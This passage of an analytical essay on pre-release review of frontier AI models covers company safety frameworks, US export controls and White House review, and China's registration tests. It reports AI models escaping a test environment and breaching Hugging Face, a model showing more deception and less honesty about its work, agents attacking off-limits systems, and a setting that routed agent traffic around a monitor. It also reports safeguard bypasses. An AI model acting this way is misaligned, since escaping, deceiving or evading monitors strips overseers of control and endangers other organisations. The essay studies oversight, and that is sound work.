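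Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow from outside. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls the framework's new governance section thin. The analysis adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The best-documented cases come from the other two companies.

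In all three, the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the model, so they may miss the same problems as the proposers.

### Adding safeguards

Of the ways a team can improve its chances of approval, adding protections to a model is the most likely to make the model safer. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. That July, two other OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

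On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model at that level, even during development. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

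In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, initially keeping its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

The announcement included evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol, with its usual safeguards off, attacked off-limits systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much Astra improved between August and September. OpenAI also built the second test itself. Still, monitoring and restricted access can prevent harm whether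 or not they impress a reviewer, and OpenAI accepted delay and extra cost to add them.

This was less clearly anticipatory compliance. Staff may have added the safeguards because they expected the advisory group to refuse without them, because the group asked for them, or because they themselves were worried about the model. The framework also required safeguards at this level, so staff were partly following a known rule.

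### A refusal in public

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping to a task's limits and persisting when it becomes difficult, and said the new model was better at persisting. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor.

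This is the kind of visible reversal that Friedrich's rule requires, so it gives some reason to think OpenAI's teams now prepare models with a possible refusal in mind. But outsiders can't tell from either news account whether the advisory group, the leadership or the board's committee made the decision, so they don't know which reviewer's refusal the teams should anticipate.

The refusal was also easier than many would be, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and in the company's own tests that older model was more honest about its work. A company whose rival had just released something much better would find it harder to refuse. OpenAI also had reason to publicise its caution, because Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

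### Choosing the tests

Teams can also influence a review through the evidence they collect. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which at that time meant doing the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

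Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the decision depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

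Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR objected to the method because following up only with people who gave worrying answers can move the results in only one direction. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help rule the higher threshold in or out, and one heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see."

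A hurried team could write the same questions, so they don't prove that anyone designed the survey to get a model approved. But such a survey makes approval more likely without making the model safer, whereas a test that can find more dangers may lead the team to fix them. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction of that research, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger.

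Critics have raised similar concerns about biology. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It is harder to judge whether a model could replace or greatly speed up the experts needed to make new ones. After reviewing Anthropic's judgement on this question for Claude Mythos 5.1, the group MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated test the group knew of dated from May 2026, when Anthropic introduced it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

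### Rewording the threshold

A company can also change the standard a model has to meet. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that its next level of security no longer had to protect a model against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal it. The policy had previously made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

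Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that people were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it. This may be correct, but the amendment still made it easier to meet the standard without improving security, and it came just before the standard first applied. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal assessments from early May to tell whether Opus 4 would have failed under the old wording.

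Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since rewriting the policy in February 2026. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If models normally become nine times more capable in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. This is harder than doubling productivity, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice the results.

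On 8 July Anthropic ruled out another case. Suppose other sources of progress weakened, so that models would improve only threefold a year without AI's help, but with it they kept improving ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it would not have accelerated, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

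Both revisions make the threshold harder to cross than a reader might have assumed. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review if a report on that model leaves out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. But it also added scrutiny in April by letting the trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report.

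In a third case, the change came even closer to a release, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, saying that the new version better matched the danger it was concerned about. Two days later, it published its safety results for Opus 4.8. The timing fits a change made to get that model approved, but it also fits a routine update before a launch. Only the model's results under both wordings could show whether the change mattered.

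OpenAI has been revising its rules too. In August, as Astra approached the critical level, the company said it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it nonetheless announced that Astra was critical under the Preparedness Framework, so in that case a pending revision did not keep the model from getting the stricter label.

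### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped that unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises only the first.

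Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It warns that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. In April it added a reminder that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right.

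In the take-it-or-leave-it model, Anthropic now sees a pause as a worse status quo. If a pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, releasing an AI model that once would have failed can look better than releasing nothing. The rewrite allowed Anthropic to release models that the old rules would have stopped, without making any model safer.

One critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The timing adds to the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected to have to keep it. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold. But Anthropic's own explanation would also lead to this timing, since a promise to pause matters only when a model comes close to the limit.

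While OpenAI was pausing some of its training that August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

That report also disclosed Anthropic's mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists failures that include directly training a production model on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. A team that cared only about winning approval would have had good reason to leave these out.

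### When the review takes place

An early review is more likely to change a model than a late one, as with draft rules at OIRA. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model before employees start using it. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced safety case reviews for large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's policy gives the company up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

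Reviewing a model after its release also makes a favourable verdict more likely because uneventful public use counts as evidence of safety. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. What persuaded it was partly its own tests and partly months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

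### What outside reviewers see

METR reviewed three Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. It could criticise them but could not stop a release. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine its developers or users. For that review, METR received the full report, including five passages withheld from the public version, saw a draft of an internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR mostly agreed with withholding the passages, but thought Anthropic could safely have published some information from one of them.

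The private answers changed METR's assessment. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded a model for seeking power. METR initially thought the report gave too little information about the scan. Anthropic then provided more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff had checked by hand. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor. It dropped another objection after a private explanation. METR recorded both changes, but readers can't judge all the information behind them.

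METR's later review of the research threshold left a better record than most pre-filing review does. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one of the risk report as it stood and one of the report with the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic would acknowledge the employee who had not directly answered and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic was going to change in response to METR, although the 14 April draft is not public.

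Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. This made Anthropic the reviewer and METR the proposer, with a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic removed nothing, and the published review still found the evidence inadequate. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information.

Anthropic's policy is to avoid reviewers "focused on writing comments that Anthropic will approve of", such as firms whose revenue comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The company selects the reviewers, but since 29 April 2026 it has needed the trust's approval. METR delivered its review of the research threshold two days before that requirement began. The review covers METR's access to documents and Anthropic's right to block publication,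 but not whether anyone paid METR for the work.

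## Government review of AI models before release

Government reviewers, unlike those inside AI companies, don't work for the developer, but as of December 2026 most of them can't refuse a model. Their powers range from giving advice to closing a market:

| Reviewer | What it can do | What happens if the developer won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The US and British testing institutes | Test a model and advise | The developer can release the model anyway |
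| The White House, under its voluntary framework | Ask for early access and help choose the first users | No legal penalty under the framework |
| The US Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access through export controls | Giving them access without a licence breaks the law |
| US federal agencies as customers | Withhold or end a contract | The developer loses the sale |
| China's internet regulator | Refuse to register a service | The service can't legally open to the Chinese public |

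All four American reviewers can examine the same American model. The US testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports, so a developer may take the institute's advice more seriously than its own powers would justify.

### Testing by agreement

The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

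CAISI tests models before their public release and may continue testing them afterwards. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can see what a model could do for someone who got past them. A developer therefore can't get a better result just by training the model to refuse the testers' questions. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims but doesn't say how many models changed. The unreleased models may have been unfinished, so they aren't evidence that any model was denied release.

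Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and no British law lets it block one. In late 2024, the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

OpenAI described some results of this testing in September 2025. CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about the company's protections against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes.

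In these cases the company fixed a fault after the testers reported it, which is correction rather than anticipation. Developers probably also fix some faults before handing a model over, since they know roughly what the testers look for.

### The voluntary framework and the export order

In spring 2026 the White House began drafting plans for its own review of AI models because it was worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could find weaknesses in the software of banks, governments and hospitals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review compulsory. Under a later draft, the government would have sought up to 90 days of access before release, while the companies wanted no more than 14. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports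 that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, phoned Trump to warn that the measure would slow innovation. Trump called off the signing, so the White House had begun making concessions before it reviewed any models.

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models.

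Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals from access, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, so the company shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

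The order came after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It was unclear how far export law reached. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the models stay in the United States while people abroad use them over the internet, so it is hard to say what has been exported.

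On 26 June the department let a group of American institutions use Mythos again, more than 100 of them according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. In a letter quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. He said the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models.

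OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month when it launched a preview for around 20 partners on 26 June. The company said it was limiting the preview "at their request", meaning the government's (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The wider launch came in July, according to DW.

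OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models off, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order can't have caused that early contact, although seeing what happened to Anthropic may have made OpenAI readier to accept the terms. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but did not expect restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

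The table separates what is known about these cases from what is not, and adds OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | What the government asked for | What the developer did | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | An end to access by foreign nationals | Shut off all customers, worked with officials on the risks, and promised to cooperate on future releases | That Anthropic will design or time later models to avoid another order |
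| GPT-5.6, June | A limited preview | Launched to about 20 approved partners | That the order against Anthropic made OpenAI readier to agree |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Not public | Submitted the model for review and released it first to a limited set of organisations | That officials' wishes, and not only OpenAI's own safety rules, shaped the limits |

OpenAI is known to have changed who could use GPT-5.6 and when, but these accounts don't show whether it also changed the model itself to satisfy officials.

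### Whether the review is voluntary

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the June order is "voluntary in form" but has mandatory implications. After the framework was finished, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain its text. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them. The complaint, quoted in Berg's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (2026), calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

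The order's text counts against the claim that it creates a licensing system, because it rules out that use. A better argument for the claim is what could happen to a company that declines review. A developer can skip the White House review and release its model, but the Commerce Department might then restrict the model, so the developer has to weigh the review against that risk.

The size of the risk is unclear. A full review can take 30 days, longer than the roughly 19 days for which Anthropic's customers lost access, but it may not delay a release at all if the developer runs it alongside its own final tests. An order after launch takes a working product away from paying customers, and on 12 June nobody knew how long the Anthropic order would last. Even a developer that thought another order unlikely could reasonably choose the review.

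By this reasoning, the review is legally voluntary but hard for a company with a very capable model to refuse. This doesn't mean the government decides every release. By the time GPT-5.6 launched, officials had told OpenAI that they supported a broader release if further tests raised no concerns, and that release came within weeks. There is also no public example of a company that declined the review and suffered for it. The Anthropic order is a poor example because it came before the framework existed.

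Outsiders can't check much of this. The seven-page framework is dated 31 July. On 4 August, the day the White House was due to brief companies on it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that weren't invited would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. In September the standards were still confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place.

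In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The White House says some of the tests need to be secret for national security. "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," a spokesperson said, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

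The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It did have to list the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The records are the framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch and five weeks before the framework, so the government was approving partners before it had finished writing the rules for doing so.

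The government said it withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. So the developers proposed customers and officials cleared them. Outsiders can't tell whether officials removed any names, or whether developers had left out customers they expected officials to dislike. Protect Democracy had asked for documents that identified the partners, so its request may not have covered messages turning a customer down.

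### The Accord and Amodei's veto

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies accepted four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company's internal controls monitor its models during training and use, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees all of it.

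The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then.

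The request is public, and the deadlines have not yet arrived. Even when a company appoints an auditor, the Accord may not be the reason. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators and that the industry had been asking for them. Companies may also be trying to prevent legislation, since the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

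A company's choice of auditor could reveal more about anticipatory compliance. Administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House therefore has a reason to pass over an auditor with such ties, however competent. There is no evidence yet that any company has done so, and if one did, the record would show only that it had hired an auditor on time.

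None of these arrangements gives the government an explicit veto over a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law requiring risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators working inside the companies. The law would let the government block a risky training run, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

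If the government could block a model's training, developers would adjust their proposals earlier. A developer who expects a refusal at release has already paid for the model and will look for the smallest change that gets it approved. Before training, the developer would instead change the plan, for example by training a smaller model or adding monitoring from the start. That could prevent dangers that arise before release, but the adjustment would be harder to observe because the more dangerous model would never exist for anyone to test.

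Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", a charge that usually means large companies favour rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Anthropic could gain this way, and evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. But the proposal would also allow Anthropic's own training runs to be refused, and the company's self-interest alone doesn't determine whether the risk is real. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that doesn't sell models, had called in June for a power to block dangerous releases.

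### Registration in China

China's government has a formal power to refuse the release of a model to the public. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

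A technical standard issued in early 2024, known as TC260-003, tells companies how to test themselves before applying. It lists 31 kinds of risk, from subverting state power to discrimination and breach of privacy. The main thresholds are these:

| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
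| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, and it may not train on a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful. A national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Its published lists include successful registrations but not refusals.

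The 5% limit on refusals exists because the easiest way to pass the other tests is to refuse everything sensitive. It covers questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. But the developer writes the question bank, so the limit does little to stop a model from refusing questions that aren't in it.

Chance alone would justify only a little extra caution. If a company draws 1,000 questions and its model's true rate of acceptable answers is exactly 90%, it will fail about half the time. At 92%, it will fail about 1% of the time. A company that restricts its model much more than this must be worried about something other than chance, such as questions it can't foresee or punishment for an answer after launch.

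Officials also run their own tests, and developers have had to guess what those tests require. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed on the first attempt for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its peers, guessed, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This account comes close to describing anticipatory compliance directly, but it is from one anonymous employee, and the company adjusted its model only after a refusal.

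Research on the models' behaviour is less direct. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. These results show restriction, but not how much of it the rules required. To measure any restriction beyond the rules, researchers would need questions that officials accept but developers block.

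DeepSeek's R1 model may show such an excess. Wired found in early 2025 that it avoided some political subjects even when people ran it outside the company's own service, where Chinese registration does not necessarily apply. But a developer that trains one model for every market would produce this result without intending to restrict anyone abroad.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

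The US government also judges models as a customer. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truthfulness, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these principles, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

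Guidance from the president's budget office followed in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Many of its requirements for vendors are administrative, such as describing the model, listing its acceptable uses and giving users a way to report biased answers. Unlike the Chinese rules, the guidance sets no pass mark.

Developers acted before the guidance was written, when no agency could yet have turned a model down under it. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions, and reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. In November Anthropic published a test that compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as even-handed 94% of the time.

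The timing of the published tests is what anticipatory compliance would produce, but that motive is inferred, and the case for it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic said it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before Trump's election. Meta announced in April 2025, three months before the July order, that its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of questions on disputed political and social topics, down from 7%. Companies also have customers of every political view who dislike a biased assistant. But Trump had already called for AI free from "ideological bias" in an order of January 2025, so a company didn't need to wait until July to learn what the new government wanted.

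Anthropic did not give way in its dispute with the military over military uses of its products. Earlier in 2026, after the dispute, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) describes the label as effectively a blacklisting. Anthropic sued and had won at least one early ruling by June. Other suppliers could see that refusal can bring penalties and that a court may limit them, so it is hard to say whether the episode made them more or less willing to comply.

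### Hazards and wishes

When a reviewer tests for a specific hazard, a developer can run a similar test first, and preparing for the review will usually make the model safer. If CAISI is going to look for vulnerabilities that would let an attacker take over a user's computer, fixing them in advance satisfies CAISI and protects the user. The reviewer's approval is then some evidence that the model is safer, even for people who know nothing about the reviewer.

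A developer that doesn't know what standard its model must meet has to study the officials who will judge it. Commerce's letter to Anthropic gave no details, and if Anthropic was right that rival models had similar weaknesses, fixing the weakness would not have been a reliable way to avoid an order. Staying in close contact with the administration would have looked safer. The Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned that the government could use its say over early users against companies in conflict with the administration, and Anthropic was already in such a conflict. But the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, and both companies' models had unusual hacking abilities. Concern about security explains the administration's actions in June 2026 at least as well as favouritism does.

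Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. It says that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Keeping the test questions secret does have a benefit the article doesn't address, because developers can't train a model to pass particular questions they have never seen. But developers can still ask officials whether a model is covered, so the companies in the process will gradually learn which models are covered, while their would-be competitors and the public won't.

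A review with a numerical threshold doesn't necessarily test for hazards. China's requirement that a model refuse 95% of certain questions is as exact as any safety test, but only some of those questions concern real dangers. Others concern criticism of the state. A developer can meet the target on both kinds and report a single figure, which doesn't show whether the model has become safer or only censors more criticism of the state.

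## How to design a review that proposers will anticipate

The solvent agency's staff will keep guessing what the president's office will accept, whatever the rules of review say. Nobody can enforce a ban on this, but whoever designs the review can change which behavior it rewards. Proposers will choose flattering evidence if that is the easiest way to win approval, so the review should make it easier to win approval by improving the proposal, which more of them will then do. The review should also leave a record that lets an outsider tell whether proposers improved the proposal or chose flattering evidence.

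### Logging changes from the first contact

GAO wanted agencies to disclose the changes OIRA suggested both before and during formal review. An agency that expects readers to see its concessions has a reason to make only those it can defend, and OIRA has a reason to request only those.

Without such a log, even an auditor with access to the files can be unable to tell whether the reviewer influenced a proposal. In 2002 the US animal health service wrote a rule on compensating salmon farmers for a disease outbreak. Before formal review, it agreed with OIRA that the federal share would be 60%. GAO could not tell whether the service would have chosen a different share on its own.

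OMB, the budget office that houses OIRA, objected that the law keeps officials' deliberations confidential. GAO replied that it was asking agencies to disclose, after a rule was published, the changes made to its draft, not the conversations behind them. That answers most of the objection. But officials could still move their bargaining to before the log begins, so someone has to define what counts as the first contact, as OIRA already did for its meetings with outsiders.

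A log also has to cover junior staff and abandoned drafts. OIRA disclosed only the documents exchanged by branch chiefs and their superiors, although the more junior desk officers exchanged most documents. Nobody had to explain the withdrawal of a draft, even when OIRA had requested it.

POGO's *OMB Violates Presidents Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking*, a watchdog group's letter to President Obama, describes the suspicion this can cause. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed that research institutions post their scientists' financial conflicts of interest on a public website. The final rule in 2011 let institutions instead give the information in writing to people who asked. POGO had heard that OIRA was attacking the website requirement, but it had received none of the documents it had requested months earlier, so it couldn't show whether the change was due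 to OIRA, NIH or the universities' objections.

### Filing the options that lost

A log of contacts would miss the solvent limit of 5, because the agency never mentioned it to anyone outside. To capture it, staff could write down the limit they would choose if the decision were theirs alone, before they consider the reviewer. They could then file that choice with the main alternatives and the evidence on each, so that the office can say whether it would have accepted 10.

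The agency might respond by filing a decoy, such as a limit of 2 that makes 20 look moderate. Opponents could quote the staff's preference for 5 in a lawsuit against the final rule. Sealing the statement until after the decision would reduce the pressure on staff to misstate their preference, but then the reviewer couldn't use it. In the model by Ali and colleagues, a second option can make an uninformed reviewer more likely to refuse everything, so this measure works best when the reviewer can judge the options it receives.

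### Giving the reviewer its own information

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator stops relying on information that the regulated companies pay for. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors had a good reason to do this if they wanted more work from the plant.

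For 233 of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. According to 3ie, which supported the trial, the auditors reported much more accurately and the plants cut their pollution. The state adopted random assignment and rechecking in 2015. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show which mattered most, but it is strong evidence that proposers behave better when they expect accurate information to reach the reviewer.

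*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, with outside evaluators working in a company's offices and having access like that of its own risk staff. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could route an agent's traffic around the monitor, and also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. An evaluator reading Anthropic's written assessments would probably have missed the first flaw.

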